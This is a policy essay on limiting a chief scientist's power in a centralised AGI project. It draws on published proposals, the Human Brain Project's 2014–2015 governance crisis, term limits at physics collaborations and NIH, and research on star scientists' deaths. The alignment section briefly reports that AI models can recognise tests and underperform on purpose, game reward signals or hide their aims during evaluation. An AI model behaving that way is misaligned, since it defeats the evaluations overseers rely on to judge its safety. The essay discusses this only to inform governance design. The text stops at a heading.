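# Checks on a Chief Scientist's Authority in a Directed AGI Project

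## What a chief scientist would control in a directed AGI project

A directed AGI project is a single, centrally managed national or international programme whose stated goal is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every kind of cognitive work. Private companies now do most of this development, in competition with one another. A directed project would replace much of that competition with one budget, one staff and one stock of compute, the processing capacity used to train, run and study AI models. Its founding charter would set out its offices, their powers and the rules for spending.

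The chief scientist of a directed AGI project is the person or small group with the last word on its scientific direction, whatever their official title. Most of the job would be the same as in any large laboratory, such as deciding which experiments run first, whom to hire, and when a result is solid enough to build on. It is unusual because nobody yet knows how to ensure that an AI system more capable than its makers does what they intend, and researchers disagree about which approach will work. Several approaches can survive among competing companies because several employers pay for them, but in a single project the chief scientist could choose the wrong one for everyone.

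Nobody has run an AGI project under a charter written to limit its chief scientist's authority, so the evidence on possible checks comes from other large science projects, funding agencies, weapons laboratories and AI companies. Some of this evidence applies to an AGI project much better than the rest.

### Who has proposed one, and where things stand

The best-known call for a directed AGI project came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to the US Congress. In 2024 it urged a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, quotes this line as a sign of where policy might go. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, criticises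 much of this nuclear talk but finds the comparison helpful in one respect, as a warning against leaving enormous responsibility with single individuals. Gibbons is referring to company heads, but the warning applies at least as well to the scientific head of a merged project.

Europe's version is named after CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, proposed a similar institution for AI, and in early 2025 the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, developed the idea into a blueprint, *Building CERN for AI*. It puts the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years. The stated mission is trustworthy general-purpose AI rather than AGI, but CFG wants an institution that could one day advance the capabilities of the world's most advanced systems, so its governance plans are relevant here.

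Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that centralising would probably do net harm because it concentrates power, and concludes more firmly that nobody should feel confident either way. Two of its arguments bear directly on a chief scientist. First, rival projects employ people with the expertise and incentive to expose one another's malpractice, and a merger would remove that check. Second, a single project's checks are set by policy, which is easier to reverse than the pressure of a competitor. Forethought asks what would stop a centralised project from ignoring its checks once it has huge amounts of power. A charter cannot fully solve this problem, but it can at least give some of the checks to people whom the project neither employs nor pays.

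As far as public documents show, no government had founded the project that the commission wanted by early December 2026. The flagship US programme is the Genesis Mission, led by the Energy Department. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that federal agencies had committed over $5 billion to it across 278 projects by July 2026. The government's site, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, presents it as an effort to apply AI to science, with 15 federal agencies taking part. The term "super intelligence" doesn't indicate the programme's purpose, because President Trump ordered in September 2026 that the term replace "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026).

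On 2 December 2026, seven countries and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative, a non-profit lab committed to open science. It starts with more than €1 billion, according to the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). Private partners have pledged €800 million over five years, and the participating countries plan to add 100 million hours of processor time a year. The lab should open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Its funding is a small fraction of what CFG asked for, and its announced aim is research breakthroughs and new European companies. But the legal body behind the lab still awaits approval, so it may be possible to influence some of its rules.

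The larger question of whether government should control AI is still disputed. In June 2026, Adam Thierer argued against political control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*. By October, Ackerman was arguing for it in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*.

### Alignment paradigms

Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as their makers intend. An alignment paradigm is a shared view of what it means for a system to be safe, which methods could make it so, and what counts as evidence that they worked. Most of the problems with a paradigm come from its standard of evidence.

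Interpretability researchers try to map what goes on inside a neural network, and they would trust a system once they understood its workings well enough to rule out dangerous ones. Other researchers want to build systems with mathematical guarantees, such as provable limits on what the system can output, and their evidence would be a proof. CFG lists both approaches among the foundational research its institution should fund. Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, instead trains a model to judge and revise its own answers against written principles, and the usual evidence of success is good behaviour across a wide range of tests.

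If a new model passes every behavioural test the project has, researchers in the training tradition will count this as progress. An interpretability researcher may answer that the model could have recognised the tests, and Hastings-Woodhouse cites evidence that models can tell testing from real use and may underperform on purpose. Someone who wants proofs will add that no finite set of tests covers every situation. Because they are all judging the same results, whoever sets the project's standard of evidence largely decides which of them is treated as right.

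Experts cannot easily settle how hard alignment is, because the systems that matter most do not exist yet. In most engineering, people build something, watch it fail and improve it. Here, losing control of a system might be irreversible, so evidence has to come from weaker models. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that alignment is probably hard if developers keep struggling with deception or with models that game their reward signal, while fixes that keep working as models grow would suggest it is easier. These signs are not conclusive, and Anthropic itself has written that the difficulty could lie anywhere from "very easy to impossible". Polling experts would not help much either. In a survey of 111 AI experts that Hastings-Woodhouse cites, most had not heard of basic concepts in the study of catastrophic risk, and familiarity with those concepts strongly predicted how seriously people took the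 danger, so the result of a poll would depend heavily on who was included.

A project pursues a paradigm through one or more agendas, which are concrete research programmes, each with its own team and questions. The main line is the agenda that receives most of the project's people and compute, and a minority agenda is one that the scientific leadership does not favour. Several agendas can share a paradigm. If a project has six interpretability teams and nothing else, its six agendas protect it against a mistaken paradigm about as well as one would.

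### Entrenchment, and being right

A paradigm is entrenched when it keeps its hold on a project through control of resources, posts and standards, regardless of new evidence. A paradigm can dominate a project without being entrenched, since a chief scientist who argues well, wins over the staff and is correct will also end up with most of the people and compute on one agenda. The two situations look alike from outside, possibly for years.

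A chief scientist's control over compute and standards of evidence can prevent evidence against their preferred approach from being found. For example, a chief scientist might back a training approach while a small interpretability team suspects the latest model of hiding its aims during tests. If the team has the compute to investigate and reviewers will consider findings about the model's internals, then finding nothing would justify some confidence in the approach. But if the team must ask the chief scientist for compute, the project accepts only test scores as evidence, and junior members expect their next contract to depend on the answer, the experiment may never happen. Everyone could then truthfully report that no evidence against the approach has appeared, although nobody has looked inside the model.

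The second version can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. The chief scientist may sincerely think the experiment would waste scarce processors, and may have been right about the last five such requests. In 2014, critics of the Human Brain Project, a European programme to simulate the brain, complained that its scientific vision had become too narrow. Network models of science suggest that a community can settle on the wrong theory too early even without a leader pushing it.

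Whoever drafts the charter cannot know which kind of chief scientist the project will get, so the checks have to be tolerable if the main line of research is correct and useful if it is wrong. Most of the disagreement about the checks is over how much burden to accept in case the main line is wrong.

### The case for a strong scientific head

A serious argument for keeping checks light is that they take time. Forethought points out that a project with a larger lead over its rivals has more room to slow down later, between human-level and superintelligent AI, when safety work is most valuable. On this view, each committee stage in the early years uses up time that the project will badly need at the end.

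A major training run also needs coherence. It has one design and one body of data, and methods that change how a model learns cannot all go into it at once. Somebody must choose among them, because a compromise between incompatible methods could be worse than any of them alone. But coherence does not always require command. CFG describes a deadlock in which nobody develops algorithms for chips that do not exist, and nobody makes the chips without algorithms to run on them. It proposes a group of "systems engineers" who can see across all the programmes and coordinate them without being in charge.

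Accountability may be the most interesting argument for putting one person in charge. When authority is shared among many people, nobody answers for a bad decision, but a board can question and dismiss a single named head. CFG complains that many public institutions audit small matters exhaustively while leaving strategic decisions obscure, and it blames added bureaucracy for the later decline in performance at DARPA, the US defence research agency.

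These points are strong for everyday decisions but weaker for the choice of paradigm, where quick agreement on a wrong answer only brings a dangerous system sooner. To hold a chief scientist accountable by dismissing them for a scientific mistake, a board also has to be able to recognize the mistake. It probably can't if everyone capable of demonstrating the mistake depends on the chief scientist for a job and a share of the compute.

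### What the published designs leave open

Hastings-Woodhouse offers the fullest design for a government project, taking no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development but asking how to make it safer if it does. The safety staff would work in sub-teams, one for each alignment agenda, because nobody can yet tell which agenda will produce results. Above them would be a civilian-led board of technical experts. An act of Congress would give the board binding authority over training models at new levels of compute and using them inside the project. The project would need formal approval, by a supermajority, at checkpoints before and after the first phase of training, before internal use, and whenever a model is to receive wider access. At each checkpoint, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that going on is safe.

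Besides the board, the project would have an internal audit team to look for weaknesses in the alignment techniques and a separate risk monitoring team to estimate the chance of catastrophe at every checkpoint. The project would have to resolve technical objections raised through a dissent channel, whereas many existing channels only record them. Any worried member of the technical staff could briefly halt a training run, but longer halts would need increasingly senior approval. The remaining features concern geopolitical crises, treaty verification and limits on handing research over to AI.

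The text doesn't mention a chief scientist. Hastings-Woodhouse includes the choice of safety agendas in a list of decisions that belong to the board, the safety teams, the project leadership and the geopolitics division, but doesn't specify who makes which decision. Elsewhere the design confines the board, as far as possible, to judging technical safety, so in practice the choice would presumably fall to whoever runs the safety teams. The sub-teams may also merge behind one direction if it "appears particularly promising", with no rule about who decides whether it does. The board can refuse a poor safety case, but if every case it receives comes from the same paradigm, the board has no worked-out alternative for comparison.

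Under CFG's proposal, a board of political representatives appoints an executive director, who can overrule and dismiss the other four directors. One of the four is the director of research, so the role of chief scientist is split between that person and the executive director. The governance chapter sets no fixed term for either, though the research programmes end after five to seven years. Panels of outside experts evaluate each programme, but the director of research appoints the panels and receives their advice. The Mission Alignment Board is more independent. It audits strategic matters and publishes some of its findings, but it has only an advisory role in the choice of programmes.

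The same blueprint calls for "multiple bold bets" and accepts that perhaps one programme in ten will reach its goal. It also reserves at least 25% of compute and staff spending for foundational research, so that money doesn't shift to projects with quicker results. This rule protects foundational research from applied work but doesn't protect one foundational approach from another, so a director of research could spend the entire 25% on interpretability without breaking it.

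### A worked example

A hypothetical project makes it easier to see what each check would cost. The project has a five-year charter and carries out six major training runs, one at its founding and one every ten months through month 50. Apart from those runs, it spends $2 billion a year on compute for alignment research, or $10 billion in total. It has one main line of research and five minority agendas. The sums are assumptions, but they are not extreme compared with CFG's figure of €30–35 billion for an entire institution over three years.

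An even split of the alignment compute would give each of the six agendas about $333 million a year. If the chief scientist instead moved 90% of it to the main line, the other five would share $200 million, or $40 million each. Each would lose nearly nine-tenths of its compute, but all five teams would keep their names and their places on the organisation chart.

Timing matters as much as money. Suppose a minority team finds a serious flaw in the main line in month 12, two months after the second run has begun. The project has eight months to examine the finding before the third run. If the examination takes a year, the third run goes ahead unchanged, and the project can't take account of the flaw until the fourth run in month 30, when half its runs have already been committed.

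## Finding the powers that let one paradigm take over

A chief scientist can defeat a rival approach without forbidding it. In the worked example, one ordinary budget decision was enough. Anyone drafting a charter should therefore start by listing the ordinary decisions that can have this effect, who makes each one, and what its misuse would look like.

| Power | How it can entrench a paradigm | Sign of misuse |
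|---|---|---|
| Dividing money and compute | Rival teams survive but cannot afford a decisive experiment | The people who divide the budget lead the teams that gain from it, or refuse requests without written reasons |
| Hiring | Junior staff learn which views lead to a permanent post | Specialists in minority agendas leave and nobody replaces them |
| Appointing reviewers | The main line faces only friendly questions | The chief scientist picks the reviewers, sits among them, or replaces them after a critical report |
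| Choosing success measures | Only the main line's kind of evidence counts | Targets change after the results arrive, or no plausible result could miss them |
| Controlling publication | Staff and outsiders hear mostly good news about the main line | Critical papers take much longer to clear than favourable ones |
| Ending programmes | Nobody remains who could find the flaw | An agenda closes before its agreed review, and its money goes to the people who closed it |

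The signs that a main line of research has become entrenched are procedural, and even these can have innocent explanations. Uneven spending is not a sign, because the main line may deserve the larger share. Suppose a project refuses 20% of the main line's requests for compute and 70% of everyone else's. The other requests may be weaker, but a board that knows both figures can tell which refusals to review. The board will only know them if someone other than the chief scientist keeps the log of requests and refusals.

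A leader's use of one power is also harder to check when the same leader holds the others. If a leader controls the budget but not the reviewers, the reviewers may notice that a promising team has run out of compute. If the leader also appoints the reviewers and sets the measures of success, the reviewers may never learn that the team had anything promising to test. In the Human Brain Project, three people held most of the powers listed here within a year of its launch. The list doesn't capture informal influence, such as a famous scientist's ability to discourage rivals.

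### One vision and a billion euros

In 2009 Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), told a TED audience that a supercomputer could simulate the whole human brain within ten years. The journalist Stefan Theil describes what followed in Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong—and How to Fix It* (2015). In January 2013 the European Commission picked Markram's proposal as one of two research "flagships", each promised about €1 billion over a decade. A jury of 25 experts from various fields, including at least one neuroscientist, had made the choice. The Commission never published their names, saying that secrecy protected them from repercussions. That is a fair concern, but the secrecy meant outsiders could not check for conflicts of interest.

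Theil blames the Commission more than Markram. Officials wanted to help European industry catch up in computing and did not insist on the usual checks when the project set up its management. Frégnac and Laurent (2014), in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?*, complained that the Commission had given nearly all the power over design, management and decisions to one university and three principal investigators. These three, Markram, Richard Frackowiak and Karlheinz Meier, formed the executive committee. Neither critic was neutral, since Yves Frégnac had worked in the project and Gilles Laurent had signed the protest letter against it.

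The project had begun to narrow before the committee used any of its powers. Frégnac (2023), in *Flagship Afterthoughts*, recalls that theorists fell out with Markram in 2011 over the research plan, and that Germany's Bernstein centres and London's Gatsby unit, both strong in brain theory, withdrew just before the grant started. The project lost some of the people best able to object from inside. But the quarrel was mostly about neuroscience, and Markram did not control the whole project. Destexhe (2021), in *In Silico, Computer Simulations from Neurons up to the Whole Brain*, notes that a separate group of laboratories, which designed computer circuits modelled on the brain, brought its own line of research into the project and kept it almost intact.

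### Closing a programme after eight months

Cognitive neuroscience studies how the brain produces perception, emotion and decisions. Stanislas Dehaene, one of the field's best-known researchers, led this part of the project. According to Science on the Net's *Row hits flagship brain plan*, the executive committee decided at the end of May 2014 to drop cognitive neuroscience from the second phase, and Dehaene withdrew on 30 May. The decision also removed eighteen laboratories. The project had started only in October 2013, so there had hardly been time for results that could discredit the work.

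Markram rejected the complaints about process, calling the charge of poor transparency "entirely groundless". Meier, who also ran the computing section, saw nothing unusual for a project of this size and suggested that biologists were less used to such projects than physicists. In 2023, Markram told Miryam Naddaf, for Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, that the arms of the project had been in dispute over funding. He also said that some neuroscientists "were not ready to be united under a single vision", which was what the critics had objected to.

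The cut also affected the project's ability to find its own errors. A simulation of the brain needs experiments to show where it is wrong, and Frégnac and Laurent argued that the second-phase plan left too little of this testing. They thought a huge database without experimental correction would be, at best, a waste of time and money. The philosophers Haueis and Slaby noted in *Brain in the Shell* that the standard of success could shift as a result. A project that ranks simulated experiments above laboratory ones can present its lack of laboratory checks as an escape from the laboratory's limits. An AGI project that accepts only test scores as evidence could likewise present its lack of work on a model's internals as a sensible saving.

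Control of information also played a part. The draft agreement for the next phase was 180 pages long, and Frégnac and Laurent worried that some of the project's partners had never had access to it.

### The letter and the mediators

On 7 July 2014, 154 scientists sent the Commission an *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014). More than 800 eventually signed it. They called for a transparent review of the project's science and management and, according to Science on the Net, wanted the Commission to name the reviewers. If it refused, they would not apply for the project's partner grants and would urge colleagues not to apply either.

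The project's advisory boards had just proposed a milder remedy. The leaders of its 13 subprojects would elect the chair, who could not lead a subproject, and the executive committee, which would serve for limited terms. Markram agreed. Zachary Mainen, who helped organise the letter, thought the proposal missed the main failing, because the project should represent all its members and neuroscientists in general.

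That autumn the board of directors set up a mediation committee of 27 scientists from inside and outside the project. Its 53-page report appeared in March 2015. Theil writes in Scientific American that all but two members agreed with the critics almost point by point. The mediators found that Markram and two colleagues controlled the board, and through it how money was distributed among 112 institutions. Markram and several other board members had funded their own projects this way. Markram was also a member of every advisory board and reported to those same boards.

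The mediators had ties of their own. Peter Dayan, one of the 27, had signed the open letter. The chair, Wolfgang Marquardt, directed the Jülich Research Centre in Germany, which later took over the project's scientific leadership. But the finding on governance doesn't depend on the mediators alone. The Commission's own reviewers had reported a few days earlier and viewed the project's progress more favorably. They also asked for decisions to be "simple, fair, and transparent", according to The Scientist's *Human Brain Project Reviewed*.

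### Markram's powers before and after the reform

On 26 February 2015, shortly before the mediators published their report, the directors voted to disband the executive committee. Science|Business' *Scientists await details of reform of the controversial Human Brain Project* (2015) reports that a 22-member governing board replaced it. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Brain Program Mired in Crisis* quotes the mediators on the posts Markram had held until then. The Human Brain Project's slides for its funders (2015) set out the planned new structure.

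| Power | Before the reform | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing money | Markram and two colleagues controlled the board that funded their own work | A much larger board governed the project, and every group, Markram's included, would have to reapply every two years |
| Running the project | Markram sat on every deciding and managing body, supervised administration and appointed members of the management team | Markram lost his executive post, and Christoph Ebell became executive director |
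| Hearing outside advice | Markram belonged to all the boards that advised the project | The plan placed outside advisers apart from both the executive and the scientific leadership |
| Choosing the science | Three people could drop an entire field | A separate Science and Infrastructure Board would lead the science, and cognitive neuroscience returned |
| Hosting the management | EPFL housed most of it | Several institutions would share it |

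According to Scientific American's *Troubled Billion-Euro Brain Project Secures Another 3 Years' Funding* (2015), the reform also let outsiders compete for €8.9 million that the project had previously kept for insiders. In September 2015 the Human Brain Project chose four projects in systems and cognitive neuroscience from groups around Europe. The Human Brain Project says this call used 10% of its core budget.

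The extent of the scientific change is less clear. The mediators had asked for fewer and more achievable goals, several complementary models, and the return of cognitive neuroscience. In September 2015 Mainen told Science|Business that nobody could yet tell whether the project would carry out the wider scientific recommendations. Dayan wanted to see the new agreement with the Commission before judging. Two months later Katrin Amunts, a brain anatomist at Jülich, said the programme had become much more focused and had picked a few functions to start with, such as memory and sleep. Several leading neuroscientists still stayed out of the project.

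Looking back over the whole decade, Frégnac concludes that when the scientific leadership moved from EPFL to Jülich, the project paid less attention to cells and molecules and more to brain imaging and to models of average activity across large groups of neurons. Frégnac attributes this shift to the change in governance, not to any new scientific insight. Frégnac's impression is that the groups with steady funding were those close to whichever institution was in charge, but nobody has done the network study that could confirm this. If Frégnac is right, the reform took the choice of science away from one leader and passed much of it to the next leader's institution. A charter can fail in the same way if it limits the chief scientist's powers but has no rule for choosing among research agendas.

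### A favourable verdict, and who reports it

In 2024 the Commission published a strongly positive review of the whole project, *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*. In it, Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues credit the project with more than 3,000 publications, detailed brain atlases and a lasting digital research platform called EBRAINS. They write that the project "responded in full" to the mediators and blame the lingering division among neuroscientists on early disturbances, miscommunications or misunderstandings.

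The five assessors were outside experts, but the people who commissioned and publicised their work had reasons to welcome a good result. The Commission directorate that had funded the project published the report, and the directorate's head wrote an enthusiastic foreword. EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* announced the findings with a quotation from Amunts, the project's scientific director from 2016 to 2023 and by then joint chief executive of EBRAINS. Helmholtz's *Successful Pioneering Work* (2024) translated a press release from Jülich. These interests don't make the assessment wrong, but a board that reads only such announcements gets its information from the project's funder, its former leaders and its successor.

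Some of the evidence in the assessment comes from measures the project set for itself. The project exceeded its targets on nine of 15 performance indicators, especially those that count the institutions using EBRAINS or contributing data to it. These figures are evidence of demand for the platform, which even the head of the rival American programme called valuable. They are weak evidence of whether the original scientific approach worked, and the project never simulated a whole human brain. Frégnac adds that the project revised many objectives and the Commission often changed the reviewers, so nobody could hold the project to one standard throughout. Frégnac found the results disappointing for the money and wants the same experts to follow such a project from start to finish.

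The favourable assessors largely agree with the critics about the decision that started the revolt. Pipa and colleagues describe the return of research that starts from behaviour and brain function as a key change, and they welcome the move away from centralised decisions. The project's later successes therefore don't justify the way three people ran it in 2014. It is also unclear whether the reform caused those successes, because the project had gained years of experience, new staff and better computers as well.

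### Two programmes without a single vision

The other flagship, the Graphene Flagship, is a tempting comparison. It aimed to develop uses for an atom-thin form of carbon, won the same competition in the same year, and expected the same amount of funding. Every subproject leader had a seat on its executive board, and a Swedish university coordinated the network loosely. The project caused little controversy. Frégnac cites its final report, according to which it delivered 60–70% of the specific applications it had promised, and credits it with 17 spin-off companies that raised over €130 million.

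Shared control may have helped, but the task was also easier to divide. Graphene researchers knew their material and wanted to commercialise it, and a company can tell fairly soon whether a new coating or sensor works. Nobody knew what a successful simulation of the brain would have to include, and alignment has a similar problem. Some of the best-known figures for graphene also came from an economic study by a firm the flagship had hired.

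The US BRAIN Initiative, which President Obama announced in April 2013, had a subject closer to Markram's and met similar doubts. Theil reports in Scientific American that the National Institute of Mental Health responded by pausing the effort and asking 15 leading brain researchers to define the programme. They spent a year on this, partly in public workshops, and settled on better tools for measuring and stimulating the brain, with many teams competing for grants. As Bio-IT World's *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* (2014) notes, the initiative had no central model on which all its research had to converge.

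Theil was writing only two years into the initiative, and concedes that peer review tends to favour familiar paradigms. The larger difficulty for a charter is that the BRAIN Initiative is a set of funding agencies with a common theme, not a directed project, and never has to commit one enormous training run to a single design. A directed AGI project could not copy the whole arrangement, but it could let outside scientists contest the plan before money is allocated, and keep the people who allocate the money separate from those who receive it.

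### Why the pressure worked

The Human Brain Project changed course, so a scientific community might be able to correct an overbearing leader without much help from a charter. But the project's critics had advantages that staff in a directed AGI project might not have.

Most of the scientists who signed the public letter didn't work for Markram. They had posts at universities and institutes across Europe, many as directors, so signing didn't put their salaries at risk. They could also refuse to take part, and the plan depended on them. The Commission had guaranteed only about half of the €1 billion. The rest was to come mostly from national funders, through grants that individual scientists would apply for and bring to the project, along with their data. By March 2015 the mediators were warning that national agencies were reluctant to become partners, according to Research Professional News.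 The project eventually received €607 million, of which the EU paid €406 million, by Naddaf's count in Scientific American.

The timing also helped, because the Commission was about to review the plan for the second phase. This gave the critics a decision to influence and a funder who could still say no. Theil doubts that the reforms would have happened without the revolt. The Commission had the power to intervene from the start, but it only began to mention governance problems after the letter.

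A secret national AGI project would remove most of these advantages. Security rules could make it a crime to publish the details that make a protest persuasive. The government would pay for everything, so no outside partner could hold back half the budget. A scientist who resigned would find few other places with enough compute to continue the work, and the project could carry on without them. An open, multinational laboratory would give its critics more power. The European Future AI Initiative, for example, plans to rely partly on processor time from the participating countries, and a country that disliked the project's direction might be able to withhold some.

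Even with everything in their favour, the neuroscientists were slow by the standards of AI development. Nine months passed between the decision to cut cognitive neuroscience and the vote to disband the executive committee, and choosing new projects in the field took more than six months after that. Suppose the chief scientist in the worked example closes a minority agenda in month 12 and its supporters move at the same speed. They change the leadership in month 21, just after the third training run has begun, and the replacement research is ready to start around month 28, two months before the fourth run begins. To help that agenda in time, the charter would have to specify in advance who can suspend a closure while an independent reviewer examines the reasons for it.

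## Limiting and rotating the top scientific post

Ending Henry Markram's control of the Human Brain Project took a public revolt and nine months. A fixed term would have removed him on a date known from the start, without anyone having to prove he had made a mistake. That matters in a directed AGI project, where the board may be unable to recognise a chief scientist's mistakes. The drawback is that a fixed term also forces out an excellent chief scientist.

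### The choices in a term limit

A charter that specifies only "a term of two years" leaves most of the important questions open. Large physics experiments elect their scientific heads, called spokespersons, so they have had to answer these questions, and their rules differ in useful ways.

The spokesperson of CMS, one of the two big general-purpose experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, serves two years and cannot be re-elected (CMS Collaboration, *The CMS Constitution*, 2015). ATLAS, the other, allows further terms, but an outgoing spokesperson needs two-thirds of the vote, while a newcomer can win with a simple majority, according to Alex Kluge's undated summary of the experiments' election rules. A renewable term lets a project keep someone outstanding, but it also gives the chief scientist a reason to please whoever decides on the renewal, which could be a government, a board or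 the staff. At the very least, the chief scientist should not make that decision. The spokesperson of AGATA, a European gamma-ray detector project, can serve two years and then two more, but has no vote on who holds the post.

The charter also has to specify when the deputies leave. Keeping them on after the chief scientist goes preserves knowledge of the project's history but probably its priorities too, and if they all leave at the same time, their successors may not know why the project made its earlier decisions. A compromise is to stagger the departures. For example, CLICdp, a group that designs detectors for a proposed CERN collider, normally avoids replacing its spokesperson and the chair of its institute board within the same three months.

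Finally, two people could share the post. The Deep Underground Neutrino Experiment in the United States has co-spokespersons. Sanford Lab reports that Sowjanya Gollapinni took over for a two-year term from Mary Bishai, who had co-led the experiment since 2023. An AGI project could choose two chiefs from different alignment paradigms, so that neither could set the standard of evidence alone. They might also block each other, and since a training run can have only one design, somebody would have to break the tie. Two chiefs from the same paradigm would rarely disagree about anything that matters here, so they would add little protection.

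Another option is a rotation in which the deputy automatically moves up. ATLAS fills the post of physics coordinator this way. It elected Aurelio Juste to serve as deputy for a year from October 2025 and as coordinator for the following year, according to IFAE's *Aurelio Juste elected Physics Coordinator of the ATLAS experiment* (2025). The successor gets a year to learn the job, but learns it from the person whose decisions they may need to reverse.

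### What happened when star scientists died

The most careful evidence on whether replacing a dominant scientist changes the science comes from biomedicine. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. A scientist may resign because the field is in trouble, but an early death usually has nothing to do with the state of the field, so it is easier to separate the effect of the departure from its causes.

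Azoulay and colleagues first identified the subfields in which each star had worked. For each paper that a star had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, an algorithm gathered other papers on the same topic. It compared titles, abstracts and keywords, and did not use citations or collaborations. Each of the 3,076 resulting clusters counted as a subfield. The economists then built 31,142 control subfields in the same way, around papers by stars who had not died. Each control paper came from the same journal and year as its match and had a similar number of authors and citations. The two stars also had to be within five years of each other in age. The estimated effect of losing a star is the change in a subfield's output after the death minus the change in the matching control subfields.

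The star's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers, while scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. Research grants followed much the same pattern. The outsiders' increase was largest, at about 38%, for papers that ended up among the most cited 1% for their year, and their output of little-cited papers didn't grow. Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions using newer ideas from elsewhere, and mostly did not build on the star's work.

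These newcomers moved effort from other subfields rather than publishing more overall, and the total number of papers in the star's subfield hardly changed. So the deaths changed the direction of research more than its quantity, and the economists are cautious about whether society gained. Direction is still the main concern for an AGI charter.

The stars had few official means of blocking outsiders. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on a panel that judged grants for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think the prospect of challenging a luminary was enough to keep outsiders away. After a star's death, outsiders' output rose by about 13% if the star had been among the more highly cited half, and by only about 4%, too little to distinguish from zero, if not.

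The star's collaborators could still keep outsiders out of a field afterwards. In the subfields of the most eminent stars, outsiders' output rose by about 14% where few or no collaborators had served on grant panels, but it didn't rise where more of them had. Outsiders also seemed to enter less where collaborators wrote many journal editorials, which the study used as a sign of editorial influence, or held a large share of the subfield's funding. These comparisons are correlations, and several are too imprecise to rely on individually, but they mostly point the same way.

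### What a limit on the chief alone would miss

A project may remain almost as closed to outsiders after its chief scientist leaves if the people who allocate compute and choose reviewers stay. Three people made up the Human Brain Project's executive committee, so a term limit on Markram alone would have left the other two in place. A charter should therefore limit the terms of everyone whose powers can entrench a paradigm, whatever their title.

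Unlike a chief scientist who has died, a former one may stay on as the project's most famous researcher, with loyal former students in several teams, and keep deterring challengers without holding any office. For one or two training runs after former chiefs leave the post, the charter can at least bar them from allocating compute or choosing reviewers, but it can't do much about their reputation.

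The biggest difference is who can enter. A biologist who wanted to move into a subfield whose star scientist had died could apply for a grant and start work in an existing laboratory. A researcher with a rival approach to alignment needs compute, and in a directed project one organisation controls most of it. A new chief scientist may want newcomers but have none because the old leadership stopped hiring them. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to big science, and expect that where research depends on expensive, specialised equipment, the rules of access will favour insiders. The closest field they could examine was large clinical trials, where the estimates were similar in size but too uncertain to settle the question.

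They also decline to draw policy conclusions, because gatekeeping may help a young field build on shared assumptions and methods. Alignment is a young field, so a supporter of a strong chief scientist could fairly cite the same study. Its results support the narrower claim that a dominant scientist can keep good ideas out without doing anything improper. The results also suggest that the benefits of a departure come slowly. The newcomers' extra papers took about five years to make up for the collaborators' lost ones, and a five-year AGI project would be over by then. AI research moves faster than biomedicine, but a drafter shouldn't count on a change of chief in month 48 to help the project before it ends.

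### Term limits that never took effect

NIH is the world's largest funder of medical research, and the directors of its 27 institutes and centres can shape entire fields. All but the head of the cancer institute, whom the president appoints, serve five-year terms that the government can renew indefinitely. In 2003 the National Academies, which advise Congress on science, recommended limiting these directors to two five-year terms and the director of NIH to two six-year terms. *Do America's Top Health Research Officials Stick Around Too Long?*, an article in the magazine Undark, reports that NIH never adopted either limit.

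Directors of NIH institutes came to serve longer. Three of the 17 who started in the 1960s served for more than a decade, compared with seven of the 16 who started in the 1990s. Anthony Fauci ran the infectious disease institute for 38 years. Richard Hodes has led the ageing institute since 1993 and is due to retire on 7 December 2026, according to Newsroom America's *NIH Aging Institute Director Dr. Richard J. Hodes to Retire* (2026).

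A second attempt, for less senior posts, went no better. In 2019 NIH announced a 12-year limit for the 272 chiefs who oversee research in its own laboratories, mainly to bring more women and minority scientists into these posts. Grens reports in *NIH Imposes Term Limits for Lab Chiefs* that 71 of the chiefs had then been in charge for more than two decades. NIH planned exceptions where a change would have "serious consequences", which any established chief could easily argue. Nina Schor, who ran the in-house research programme from 2022 to 2025, told Undark that the policy was still not in force in September 2025.

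The people responsible for carrying out these limits would have had to remove their own colleagues. A new project has a chance to avoid this because its drafters can set the limit before anyone holds the job. The limit should take effect without a further decision by the leadership, and any exception should need approval from outside the project.

It is harder to establish whether the long stays did much harm. Robert Cook-Deegan, who has written on the history of NIH and favours limits, told Undark that the heart and lung institute did very little for research on tobacco control compared with the cancer institute under Claude Lenfant, who headed it from 1982 to 2003. Yet smoking is more likely to kill through heart and lung disease than through cancer. This illustrates well how one person's priorities can last for two decades, but it is a single case.

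Former directors counter that the job takes time to master and that turnover can stall important projects. Story Landis, who ran the neurological institute until 2014, preferred rigorous reviews to a fixed limit but later leaned towards a 10-year maximum. Landis's successor, Walter Koroshetz, suggested 10 to 15 years. Limits that long may suit a permanent agency, but they would never take effect in a five-year project.

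### When renewal becomes political control

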